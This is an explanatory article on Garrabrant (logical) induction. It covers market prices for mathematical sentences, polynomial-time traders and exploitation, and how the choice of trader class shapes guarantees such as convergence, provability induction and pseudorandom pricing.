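# Garrabrant induction with polynomial-time traders: why that class was chosen and how it sets the strength of the guarantees

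## What is Garrabrant induction, and what is a polynomial-time trader?

Garrabrant induction, also called logical induction, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted, and revising them as proofs come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the method. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Under the paper's criterion, no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profit from these prices at limited risk. The strength of the method's guarantees depends on which class of traders the criterion covers.

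### A digit of pi

Anyone who knows the definition of pi has all the information needed to work out whether its 87,653rd decimal digit is a 7. Until they do the calculation, a probability of about 10 per cent seems sensible. This uncertainty differs from uncertainty about a coin toss, which requires an observation to resolve.

Ordinary probability theory rules out an answer of 10 per cent. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then the statement that it is a 7 follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" logically implies it, and it must be at least as probable as 1+1=2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning means the statement can be no more probable than 1+1≠2. The theory thus describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what she knows, an objection that Garrabrant and colleagues trace back at least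 to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Later authors proposed suspending the law until somebody proves the implication, but that leaves open which probabilities to assign in the meantime.

### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

In this theory, a *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The list for day n gives every sentence of a formal language a rational price between 0 and 1, and a price of 0.75 means a probability of 75 per cent on that day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner who fills in a very large spreadsheet, one column a day. Each column records what she believes that day, as distinct from what she could work out given more time. For example, she can see at once that 1+1 is even, but to tell whether a long sum of ones is even, she has to count them.

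The market runs alongside a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that reveals a finite set of proven sentences each day and never withdraws any. The standard example reveals, on day n, every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters, so theorems with longer proofs appear later. The aim is for the market to price sentences accurately before the deductive process reaches them.

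Valuing shares in the meantime requires a set of outcomes that are still possible. A *world* assigns true or false to every sentence. A world is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence revealed so far true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. These are the only requirements, so a world in which 1+1=2 is false remains plausible until the revealed sentences settle "1+1=2". A world that makes both a sentence and its negation true is never plausible. This weak definition is practical because a computer can use a truth table to check a finite list of sentences for correct use of "and", "or" and "not", whereas no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence is consistent with arithmetic.

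### What a trader does in one day

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader with a basic grasp of arithmetic and some doubts about Goldbach's conjecture buys 4 shares of "1+1=2" and sells 3 shares of "1+1≠2" and 1 of Goldbach's conjecture. The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47.

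The order is worth exactly zero at the day's prices, because the cash paid equals the market value of the shares, but its final value depends on which world is considered. In a world where 1+1=2 and Goldbach's conjecture fails, the trader gains $1.53. If 1+1=2 and the conjecture holds, it gains $0.53. Until 1+1=2 is proved, a world where 1+1≠2 and the conjecture holds is also plausible. In that world, the 4 shares the trader bought are worthless, it owes $4 on the shares it sold, and its total loss is $6.47.

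A *trading strategy* is an order of this type in which the numbers of shares may depend on prices. The dependence has to take the form of an *expressible feature*: a formula built from rational numbers and the prices of particular sentences on particular days, up to and including the current one, by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two values, and a safe form of division that never divides by anything smaller than 1. Write price(φ, 6) for the price of a sentence φ on day 6. Then

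max(0, price(φ, 6) − price(ψ, 7))

is an expressible feature. If φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7, its value is 0.3, and a strategy that uses it as a coefficient buys 0.3 of a share.

Such formulas are enough for arbitrage. For example, a strategy for day 5 can buy price(not-not-φ, 5) − price(φ, 5) shares of φ and sell the same number of shares of "not-not-φ". If φ is priced at 50 cents and its double negation at 60, the strategy buys a tenth of a share of φ, sells a tenth of a share of "not-not-φ", and makes 1 cent. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the profit is safe and the strategy needs no estimate of whether φ is true. If the prices were reversed, the coefficients would change sign, and the same formula would sell φ and buy "not-not-φ".

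A *trader*, finally, is an infinite sequence of trading strategies, one for each day.

### Why strategies must be continuous

All the permitted operations are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in prices makes only a small change in the order. Whoever sets the prices has to account for trades that themselves depend on those prices, and without continuity there might be no acceptable prices.

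Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the danger with a sentence χ that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A standard technique of Kurt Gödel's makes it possible to write such sentences in arithmetic. A share of χ pays 1 dollar if the market prices it below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise therefore gains at least 50 cents at any price. If it used a new sentence of this type for each bet and waited for one bet to settle before placing the next, it would make unlimited profit against any market, so no set of prices could satisfy a criterion that admitted such traders.

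A continuous strategy cannot switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither. Suppose a trader buys one share at 49 cents or less, sells one share at 51 cents or more, and buys (0.50 − price)/0.01 shares in between, where a negative number means a sale. The formula gives zero at 50 cents, so if the market posts that price, the trader makes no trade. If a strategy buys at every price, the market can charge 1 dollar, and a share bought at that price never yields a profit. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.

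One can think of the restriction as giving a trader each price only to finite precision. The precision may improve from day to day as the trader uses a ramp narrower than the 2 cents above, and the market then has to set its price more exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences in which the nth is true exactly if its price on day n is below some level p, and they prove that this price tends to p as n grows.

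### Exploitation, or buying "1+1=2" at 50 cents

A trader *exploits* a market if the values of its holdings, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above. Garrabrant and colleagues' simplest example is a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader that buys one share every day.

After n days the trader has spent n/2 dollars and owns n shares. Its holdings are worth n − n/2 = n/2 dollars in a world where 1+1=2, and −n/2 dollars in a world where 1+1≠2. Suppose, for illustration, that the deductive process reveals "1+1=2" on day 100 and that nothing revealed earlier settles it.

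| Day | Worth if 1+1≠2 | Worth if 1+1=2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 99 | −49.50 | +49.50 |
| 100 | no longer plausible | +50.00 |
| 1,000 | no longer plausible | +500.00 |

No plausible value falls below −$49.50, and the values rise without bound, so the trader exploits the market. If the proof appears on day t instead of day 100, the worst plausible loss is (t − 1)/2 dollars, which may be large but is fixed.

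The definition counts every day, so a trader's risk along the way matters as much as its final result. If the market had set the same price for a sentence that the deductive process never settles, the plausible values after n days would run from −n/2 to +n/2. They would have no lower limit as n grows, so the purchases would not exploit the market. A trader can also fail to exploit the market while making a profit. Suppose it buys 10 shares of a sentence and resells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. It gains in every round, but midway through each one it stands to lose more than in any earlier round, so the plausible values again have no lower limit.

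A trader can exploit the market even if none of the sentences it holds is ever proved. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents each and 10 of ψ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, at least one of the two batches pays 10 dollars in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least 5 dollars more than they cost. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader exploits it.

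A trader can also exploit a market through gains that are merely possible. Suppose the price of a sentence that will never be proved or disproved halves each day, from 50 cents to 25 to 12.5. A trader that buys one share a day never spends more than 1 dollar in total, but after n days it holds n shares, which are worth n dollars in a plausible world where the sentence is true. The trader exploits this market even though its shares will never pay out.

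### The criterion

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a *logical inductor*. Their main theorem is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, which they prove by constructing one. In particular, any theory whose axioms a computer can list, such as Peano arithmetic, has a computable logical inductor.

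The criterion allows a trader to make money if its profit stays finite or its risk is unlimited. It is still demanding, because a logical inductor has to withstand all polynomial-time traders at once. Suppose the price paid by the earlier buyer of "1+1=2" rises over time. After the proof, each share earns the buyer 1 dollar minus its price. If the price on day n were 1 − 1/n, the gains would add up like 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit, so the buyer would still exploit the market. If the price were 1 − 1/n², the buyer's profit would be finite. But a trader that bought n shares on each day n, starting after the proof, would gain n × 1/n² = 1/n each day, and its profit would again be unlimited.

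The idea comes from an argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti that a rational person's betting prices must obey the laws of probability. They argued from cases in which breaking those laws exposes someone to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. For example, suppose someone will trade shares of φ and shares of "not φ" at 60 cents each. An opponent can sell him one of each for 1.20 dollars, pay out 1 dollar on whichever is true, and keep 20 cents.

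That standard is too strict for mathematics, because only someone who knows every logical truth can meet it. Someone who prices "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents can lose to an opponent whose only advantage is having calculated the digit. The opponent buys if the digit is a 7 and sells if it is not, and his profit is certain because the digit could not have been otherwise. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that, to run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the other party does not.

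Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weakening of this condition. A reasoner fails the criterion only if an efficient algorithm can produce a betting scheme that exposes it to unlimited possible losses, so a single loss is not enough. The criterion is stricter than the classical argument in one respect. A Dutch book needs a sure gain, but the trader with the halving prices exploits the market through a gain that is only possible. The weaker criterion still seems to provide most of what one wants from the original. Logical inductors meet twelve requirements on good reasoning. The researchers designed for only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and derived the other ten.

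### What the polynomial bound limits

An infinite sequence is efficiently computable if there is a program that, given n, outputs the nth member in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. A trader is a sequence of strategies, so the definition applies to it directly. Each trader has its own polynomial, and no single exponent bounds the whole class. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, remark that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition"; one reason for choosing it is its convenient closure properties.

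The polynomial that limits a trader's running time is in the day number n itself. Complexity theorists usually measure running time against the length of the input, and 1,000,000 is only seven digits long. On day 1,000,000, a limit equal to the square of the number of digits would allow 49 steps, while a limit of n² allows a trillion. Formally, the trader's program receives n in unary, as a row of n strokes, so the length of its input is n.

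Known methods compute the first n digits of pi in a number of steps polynomial in n, so a trader can compute the 87,653rd digit, the one in the opening example, by day 87,653. When Garrabrant and colleagues need digits that traders can't compute in time, they ask on day n about the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than any polynomial.

The polynomial-time bound applies only to writing down the day's strategy. The program that implements a trader receives the day number n but not the prices. It outputs a formula containing symbols like price(φ, 6). The actual prices are substituted afterwards, and this step doesn't count toward the trader's running time. Suppose the market takes 2^1000 steps to compute its price for φ on day 1,000. No trader could do that computation in any reasonable time. But the expression "price(φ, 1000)" is only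 a few characters long, and a strategy that contains it responds to the price exactly as if the trader had known it.

Traders can also keep track of their past trades in this way. To prove that the price of every sentence converges, Garrabrant and colleagues build a trader that buys a sentence when its price is low, sells when it is high, and never holds more than one share. How much it may buy today depends on what it bought before, which depended on earlier prices. The program isn't given any of those numbers, so each day it writes out the definitions of all its past trades again, as formulas in the price symbols, and adds one for the new trade. The text for day n has 3n + 2 short equations, which can easily be written in polynomial time.

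A trader's formula takes prices as inputs, so the trader doesn't have to compute them. If traders had to compute prices themselves, a market whose prices took long enough to compute would leave every polynomial-time trader unable to determine whether a sentence was underpriced or overpriced. Traders could then exploit a bad price only by betting without access to it. A trader's use of prices is still restricted, because the formula must be short enough to write in the time allowed and must use only the continuous operations. For instance, a trader cannot buy only when the tenth decimal of a price is odd.

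As with prices, a trader only has to write down the sentences it buys and sells, not work out whether they are true. Writing "program p outputs 0 on input n" takes little time, however long p would run, so a trader can bet on the results of computations it could never carry out. Any profit from the bet has to wait until the deductive process settles the sentence, and the definition of exploitation doesn't limit how long that can take.

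## Why were the traders limited to polynomial time?

The choice is partly arbitrary, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework does not depend on it. A stricter limit, such as a number of steps proportional to n², would give what they call "dumber" inductors that take less time to compute, and a looser limit would give smarter ones that take more. Traders limited to linear time (proportional to n) would also work, but the market would lose some of its properties. The method needs only a way to list the traders and a way to list the provable sentences.

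Polynomial time was chosen for its closure properties. A class is closed under an operation if applying the operation to members of the class always produces another member. To prove that logical inductors have some property, one typically assumes that a market lacks it and builds a trader that would exploit that market. The proof works only if the new trader belongs to the class, and many of these traders do a lot of bookkeeping or run other traders as subroutines.

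### Keeping accounts

The trader used to prove convergence keeps track of its holdings by rewriting all its past trades each day, in 3n + 2 equations on day n. The paper notes only that this takes polynomial time, but the growth rate is easy to work out. The equations mention the prices of days 1 to n, and each day's number has up to about log n digits, so the text has on the order of n log n characters. This outgrows every fixed multiple of n, so a linear-time trader cannot write the text one character at a time, but an O(n²) trader (one whose running time stays below some fixed multiple of n²) has more than enough time.

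Other traders need more than O(n²) time. One of them is used to prove that the price of a sentence cannot tend to zero unless the theory refutes the sentence. Like the earlier buyer at halving prices, it accumulates shares while spending at most 1 dollar, because it waits to buy its kth share until the price is below 1/2^k. It keeps a separate account for each purchase, and Garrabrant and colleagues estimate that writing its strategy takes on the order of n³ log n time.

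The property still holds against O(n²) traders, because a trader that needs less computation can do the same job. This trader opens its kth account only on day 2^k and keeps a running total for each account. On day n it then has at most log n accounts, and its text has about n(log n)² characters. The paper leaves out calculations of this kind. Without the polynomial limit, every other proof would need a similar redesign and count.

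Restating past trades can raise the exponent of a trader's running time by one. Suppose a trader can write its new trade for day i in i^c steps if it may refer to its past trades by name. Writing out all its trades through day n takes 1^c + 2^c + … + n^c steps, which is at most n^(c+1). The trader therefore always remains in the class of polynomial-time traders, though it may fall outside a class with a fixed exponent.

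Bookkeeping also includes finding out which bets the deductive process has settled. A trader that buys shares in a new theorem each day, while keeping at most one share outstanding, must check whether its earlier purchases have been settled. Its program contains a copy of the deductive process and, on day n, runs the copy for at most n steps. If the copy doesn't settle a bet within that limit, the trader treats the bet as open and tries again the next day with a little more time. The check takes on the order of n² steps per bet. With up to n bets, one day's accounts take about n³ steps, and a program that also redoes the accounts of every earlier day needs about n⁴.

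### Running other traders

Some proofs need one trader that runs a whole sequence of others. Garrabrant and colleagues allow this under three conditions: a program can efficiently generate every trader's program, a single exponent c limits all their running times, and the kth trader makes no trades before day k. On day n the combined trader runs at most n programs for about n^c steps each, so it takes about n^(c+1) steps in total, which is still polynomial.

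The shared exponent matters because if trader k took n^k steps, the nth trader alone would take n^n steps on day n, which grows faster than any polynomial. A polynomial-time trader therefore cannot run *all* the polynomial-time traders in this way. LIA, the algorithm that computes the prices, has to account for all of them, but it doesn't have to run in polynomial time.

The combined trader must budget as well. Suppose the market keeps offering investments that are certain to pay off eventually, each by at least some fixed fraction of the number of shares traded, but after unpredictable delays. A trader that took all of them in full could go ever deeper into debt while it waited. Garrabrant and colleagues' trader avoids this by multiplying each new investment by 1 minus the amount still outstanding. If the first investment has size 0.6, the trader takes all of it. If a second of size 0.5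 arrives while the first is open, the trader takes 40% of it, which adds 0.2 and brings the amount outstanding to 0.8. It would then take only 20% of a third. The total outstanding never exceeds 1, and each investment frees its share of the budget when it matures.

The combined trader would exploit any market that kept offering such investments without their shrinking in size. A logical inductor therefore cannot offer them indefinitely, and several of the proofs about convergence and calibration use this result. If the parts are linear-time traders, the combined trader takes about n² steps, so it is not itself linear-time and the same proof fails.

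### Changing the machine

Running times also depend on the computer. A trader that trades only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on must decide whether the day number n, given as a row of n strokes, is a power of two. A Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) with two memory tapes can count the strokes in binary on the second tape, which takes time proportional to n. A machine with one tape can repeatedly cross off every other stroke, which takes about n log n steps, and a classical theorem shows that no one-tape machine can do the task in linear time. Whether the trader belongs to the linear-time class therefore depends on the number of tapes.

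In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the line between polynomial and exponential time doesn't depend on almost any such details. Quantum computers may be an exception, because they can solve some problems in polynomial time that no known method can solve in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. Aaronson considers it a strength of the distinction that it reflects a difference this large.

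The table sets the three candidate limits against what the proofs ask of them.

| Task | Linear time | O(n²) time | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the convergence trader's equations | Not on a Turing machine: n log n | Fits | Fits |
| Restate all past trades | Can rise to n² | Can rise to n³ | Stays polynomial |
| Run n traders from the class | About n² | About n³ | Stays polynomial if they share an exponent |
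| Move from two tapes to one | Can rise to n² | Can rise to n⁴ | Stays polynomial |

### Listing the traders with a clock

LIA takes one more trader from a list into account each day, so a computer must be able to produce the list. This looks difficult at first for polynomial-time traders, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a given program runs in polynomial time.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a standard method to list the polynomial-time traders without having to decide which programs run in polynomial time. They pair every program M with every polynomial f that has whole-number coefficients, and each pair defines a trader. On day n, the trader runs M on input n for at most f(n) steps. If M halts in that time and outputs a valid trading strategy, the trader uses it. Otherwise, it makes no trade.

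Suppose M takes exactly n³ steps to write its strategy for day n. If M is paired with f(n) = n², it runs out of time on every day after the first, and the resulting trader does nothing on those days. If M is paired with f(n) = n³ + 5, it always finishes. Every trader on the list is efficient because f limits its running time, and every efficient trader is on the list because its program is also paired with a large enough polynomial. The list contains many duplicates and idle traders, but they do no harm.

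The same trick works with limits of the form a·n or a·n², and also for exponential-time traders, so it gives no reason to prefer polynomial time to these. It fails for all traders whose programs always halt, because no formula gives the time at which to stop each program. A short argument shows that no other method can list that class either.

No computer program can list all of these traders without also including programs that fail to halt. If one could, we could define a new trader that, on day n, computes what the nth trader on the list does that day and does the same, but with one extra share of "1+1=2". This computation always finishes, so the new trader belongs to the class and must be on the list, say at number 58. But then on day 58 it would have to buy one more share than it buys, which is a contradiction.

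Listing every program, whether or not it halts, would not help, because LIA would eventually run one that never outputs a strategy and would then post no more prices. The construction would therefore not give a computable market for this class of traders.

### Polynomial time as a standard of feasible reasoning

Polynomial time is more convenient than n² time because of its closure properties, but exponential time has similar ones. The case for stopping at polynomial time rests partly on how much computation the prices require and partly on a philosophical idea. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Aaronson's essay as one of their inspirations.

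Aaronson addresses the same problem as logical induction, that formal accounts of knowledge credit people with every consequence of what they know. He proposes looking at which families of questions a person can answer in a reasonable time. Someone asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 can confirm it quickly, since the product is 40² − 3². Asked for the prime factors of 1591, the same person may be stuck, although the two answers contain the same information. This difference makes sense if the person knows a fast way to multiply numbers but not to factor them, and is puzzling if knowledge is a list of facts.

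Combining known methods might eventually produce a method for everything, which would bring omniscience back into an account based on methods. Alan Cobham showed in 1965 that this need not happen. He started with simple functions, such as addition and multiplication, and rules for building new functions from them, such as feeding the output of one into another or repeating a step a limited number of times. The functions built this way are exactly those that a machine can compute in polynomial time. Exponentiation is not among them, because its result can be too long to write down in polynomial time. Later logicians arrived at the same class from purely logical definitions, and Aaronson calls it a "wide target in conceptual space". He also considers it a useful middle ground, because the difference between n and 2n steps depends too much on current technology, while the difference between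 finite and infinite is too coarse to capture distinctions that people care about, such as the one between checking a solution and finding one.

Most of the guarantees of logical induction similarly concern infinite sequences of sentences. However, Cobham's thesis measures running time against the number of digits in the input, while the traders' limit is a polynomial in the day number itself. Trying every possible divisor of n is far too slow by Aaronson's standard, but a trader has time to do it on day n. Aaronson's argument therefore supports the traders' limit only if the day number stands for how long the reasoner has had to think.

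Critics usually object that polynomial time includes methods too slow for anyone to use. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as efficient, but it needs 10^100 steps when n = 10. Aaronson compares n^10,000 steps with 1.00000001^n, which is exponential but stays smaller until n reaches about 31 trillion. He answers that, in practice, polynomial-time methods have usually been usable and exponential ones have not.

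That answer is weaker for logical induction. It relies on the algorithms people find for problems they want to solve, whereas a logical inductor must resist exploitation by every polynomial-time trader, including those whose running time grows as n^100. Including these impractical traders makes the criterion harder to satisfy and the prices harder to compute, but it doesn't weaken the guarantees.

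The polynomial limit restricts what a trader can do over an endless sequence of sentences, but not what it may know about any single one. A program may contain any finite list of answers, so whether Goldbach's conjecture is true or false, some polynomial-time trader has the right answer written into its program. Aaronson gives a related example from chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board would take something like 10^60 steps, which counts as polynomial because the number is fixed, even though nobody can play perfect chess. His general reply to such cases is that claims about large n should count as explanations until someone shows that the constants involved are absurd.

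### Showing the traders what has been revealed

The method doesn't require the sentences to be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some could describe the bits of a webcam image, so that one market would predict both theorems and observations. But their definition of a deductive process requires it to be computable, and there may be no program that reproduces what a camera will record or how a coin will land. If the process reports coin tosses, a trader can no longer run its own copy of the process to determine which bets have been settled.

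A proposed repair gives the trader's program a second input. On day n, the program receives both n and the sentences revealed up to day n − 1, and it counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in n plus the total length of those sentences. The definition of exploitation and the pricing algorithm can be adapted to match.

The time a polynomial-time trader is allowed then depends on how much the deductive process reveals. If the process reveals one coin toss a day, the sentences revealed by day n have a total length of about n log n, and a polynomial in that length is still at most a polynomial in n. The standard example instead reveals, by day n, every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. For every sentence φ, the theorem "φ or not φ" has a short proof, and the number of sentences of a given length grows exponentially with the length. The process has therefore revealed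 exponentially many theorems by day n, and a trader allowed time polynomial in their total length has time exponential in n.

Giving the traders only the coin tosses or sensor readings avoids most of this, since they can still compute the mathematical part of the process themselves. Their time limit would then grow with the amount of data received, so a sensor that had delivered 2^n readings by day n would again allow exponential time.

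## Which guarantees depend on how powerful the traders are?

How much a logical induction guarantee relies on the polynomial-time limit depends on what the trader in its proof has to write each day and how long writing it takes.

A proof that uses a slow trader doesn't show that the guarantee needs one, because a faster trader may also work. For example, a faster trader can replace the n³ log n trader described earlier. The table lists the main guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues prove. They often give a trader's running time only as "polynomial". The last column is an inference from the traders, not a result in the paper.

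| Guarantee | Trader that enforces it | Stated time to write day n's strategy | What a weaker class would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every price converges | Buys a sentence low, sells it high, holds at most one share | Polynomial (n copies of three equations) | Nothing at O(n²); this proof fails at linear time |
| Limiting prices obey the laws of probability | Repeats one fixed trade every day from some day on | O(log n) | Nothing, as long as prices converge |
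| A price tends to 0 only if the theory refutes the sentence | Buys its kth share below 1/2^k | O(n³ log n) | Nothing at O(n²), with a thriftier trader |
| The nth theorem of a family costs nearly 1 dollar by day n | Buys the nth theorem on day n if it is cheap | Polynomial | Families that take too long to write |
| The price of an unpredictable sentence matches the frequency of truth | Buys or sells when the price is off that frequency | Polynomial, with O(n²) for each check on an old bet | Better prices where only slower methods can predict |
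| Prices respect relations between sentences | Trades a bundle with a known total payout | Polynomial | Relations that take too long to write |
| Conditional prices also form a logical inductor | Turns each bet into a conditional bet | Polynomial | This proof, if the conditions keep accumulating |
| If a family's prices will reach some level later, they do so by day n | Runs one small trader for each sentence | Polynomial | This proof, under any fixed exponent |
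| Statements about current prices have accurate prices | Compares a price with the price of a statement about it | Polynomial | Some families and some precision |
| Current prices match expected later prices | Buys now, resells on a set later day | Polynomial | Later days that it cannot identify in time |

### Where prices end up

The second row is the guarantee that the prices a market finally settles on are coherent. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough for this: theorems have probability 1, refuted sentences have probability 0, and if the theory rules out φ and ψ both being true, the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues enforce these conditions with four very simple traders.

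Suppose the price of φ settles at 30 cents, ψ at 40 and "φ or ψ" at 80, although the theory rules out both φ and ψ being true. After some day s, the prices stay close to these values, and φ and ψ are not both true in any plausible world. Each day after s, a trader can buy one share each of φ and ψ for a total of about 70 cents and sell one share of "φ or ψ" for about 80. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains about 10 cents a day.

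The trader's program contains the number s, so the trader doesn't have to compute it. The class has a program for every possible s, and one of them starts at the right time. On day n, the trader writes a few price symbols with the number n in them. This takes on the order of log n steps, so a class far weaker than polynomial time would also contain this trader.

The convergence trader also has its constants built in: one sentence and two prices, say 40 and 60 cents, that the sentence's price keeps crossing. It needs more time only for its bookkeeping.

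A limit doesn't depend on how soon a trader acts, so polynomial-time traders can enforce guarantees about things that take much longer to compute. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in a market for pure logic, the limiting price of "the first k standard axioms of set theory are all true" stays above some fixed positive level for every k, provided the axioms are consistent. The list of axioms is infinite, so if their prices were independent and each 50 per cent, the whole list would have probability zero.

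The same holds for any consistent list of sentences that a program can produce, however slowly. If the kth sentence takes 2^k steps, a trader can run the program for n steps on day n and use each sentence once it appears. It trades later than a faster trader would, but the limit is the same.

Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor combines all computable hypotheses about a sequence of bits, giving more weight to simple ones and setting no limit on their running time. The predictor itself is uncomputable. Even with polynomial-time traders, a logical inductor's limiting prices give every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it, provided the theory leaves those bits completely open.

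### Pricing theorems before their proofs

The guarantee that Garrabrant and colleagues call *provability induction* concerns how soon the prices of theorems approach 1 dollar, as well as whether they do. Suppose φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are theorems, and a program can write the nth in time polynomial in n. Then the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1 dollar as n grows, however long the proofs are.

For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory cannot prove this in general. The theory can still prove each case "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n", because running the program settles it. For large enough n, if the run on input n takes far more than n days, the market must price that case near 1 dollar long before the deductive process reveals it.

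To prove the theorem, suppose the price of φₙ on day n falls below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader can exploit this as follows:

1. On day n, it writes down φₙ.
2. It checks which of its earlier bets the deductive process has settled, and sets its budget at 1 share minus the shares still open.
3. It spends its whole budget on φₙ if the price is 90 cents or less, buys nothing at 95 cents or more, and buys a proportionate amount in between.

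Let B be the total number of shares bought so far. They cost at most 0.95B dollars. All but at most 1 of them belong to settled bets, and each of those is worth 1 dollar. In every plausible world, the trader's holdings are therefore worth at least

(B − 1) − 0.95B = 0.05B − 1 dollars.

The trader never risks more than 1 dollar, and after 1,000 shares it is at least 49 dollars ahead.

The last step is to show that B grows without limit. If it didn't, then after some day the trader would buy less than half a share in total. Its older bets would eventually settle, leaving it with more than half its budget. The next time the price fell below 90 cents, it would buy more than half a share, contradicting that bound. The trader therefore exploits the market, so no logical inductor can have such prices. The same argument works for any level below 1 dollar.

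Step 1 requires the family to be efficiently computable. Steps 2 and 3 are bookkeeping, which takes polynomial time for the reasons given earlier. The trader's running time doesn't depend on the length of the proofs, because the trader only waits for them.

Many families of sentences are so easy to write that almost any class of traders could write them. In one family, the nth sentence states that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, where f is any computable function. Even if f grows as fast as the Ackermann function, the sentence contains only a fixed program for f and the number n, so writing it takes about log n steps. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, every sentence in the family is a theorem, and the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1 dollar as n grows.

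Other families take longer to write because the trader has to compute what to put in each sentence. "The 100th prime is 541" is short, but a trader must find the nth prime to write the true sentence of this form for each n.

### Learning late

Suppose it takes n³ steps to write the nth theorem of some family. A polynomial-time trader can write it on day n. A trader limited to n² steps on day n has to wait until day n^1.5, when its limit reaches (n^1.5)² = n³ steps. Ignoring constants, this slower trader can write the 100th theorem on day 1,000 instead of day 100.

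Traders in the weaker class can bet on every theorem in the family, but with a growing delay. For example, a trader names the 10,000th theorem on day 1,000,000. The delay is longer if the trader has to write out all its earlier theorems to keep accounts. Writing out the first 100 theorems takes about 100⁴/4 = 25 million steps, so a trader limited to n² steps on day n can't do it before day 5,000.

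Polynomial-time traders can also name theorems ahead of schedule. On day n they can write theorem number n², which takes (n²)³ = n⁶ steps, so they can name the 100th theorem on day 10. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore regard the choice of day n for the nth sentence as arbitrary, since the guarantee would be the same for any other polynomial schedule. If traders were limited to n² steps, the schedule would matter, because changing it would change which families of sentences they could name in time.

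Whether the delay matters depends on the deductive process. If the process reveals the nth theorem on day 5n, the 100th theorem appears on day 500. Polynomial-time traders can correct its price on day 100, 400 days before it appears, but the n² traders can do so only on day 1,000, 500 days after it appears. The n² traders are too late for every theorem after the 25th. If the nth theorem instead appears on day 2^n, the 100th appears around day 10^30, and a correct price on day 1,000 is almost as useful as one on day 100.

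For some patterns, no reasonable delay helps. One example is the statement that the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. Any trader can write this sentence quickly, but to bet only on the true cases it must know the digits. For n = 3 the position is 61, but for n = 4 the position itself has far too many digits to write out. Known methods for computing the digit take about as many steps as the position, so waiting until day n², or even day 2^n, leaves the trader no better off, and the market's prices must be based on something else.

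### Unpredictable to whom?

A sensible price for "this digit is a 7" is 10 cents, and logical inductors arrive at it if the digits are hard for the traders to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, under every rule a polynomial-time trader could use to pick infinitely many of them, the proportion of true sentences among those picked tends to p. A rule may use the market's prices and may give a sentence partial weight. The paper proves that for such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

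The proof reuses the earlier trader with a lower price threshold. Suppose p is 10 per cent but the price keeps falling below 6 cents. The trader spends its whole budget at 6 cents or less, buys nothing at 8 cents or more, and keeps at most 1 share open. Its purchases are themselves a rule for picking sentences, so about 10 per cent of its shares must pay out. Once it has bought enough shares for the proportion to be at least 9 per cent, its holdings are worth at least

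0.09B − 1 − 0.08B = 0.01B − 1 dollars,

which grows without limit. If the price is too high, the trader sells instead. Provability induction is the case p = 1: every sentence in the sequence is true, so no rule can pick out a worse selection.

The 10 cent price for the Ackermann digits depends on an assumption nobody has proved, that no polynomial-time rule can pick out a set of these digits in which more or fewer than one in ten are sevens. Whether this kind of assumption holds depends on the class of traders. Polynomial-time traders can compute the nth digit of pi on day n, so the market must price "the nth digit is a 7" near $0 or near $1. If the traders were too weak to compute the digit in time, a price of 10 cents for the same sentence could also be consistent with the theorem.

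The trader class therefore affects this guarantee in two ways. A weaker class has fewer rules, so more sequences count as pseudorandom and the theorem applies to more of them. But for those additional sequences, the theorem requires the price to be only an average, whereas a stronger class would require a more informative price.

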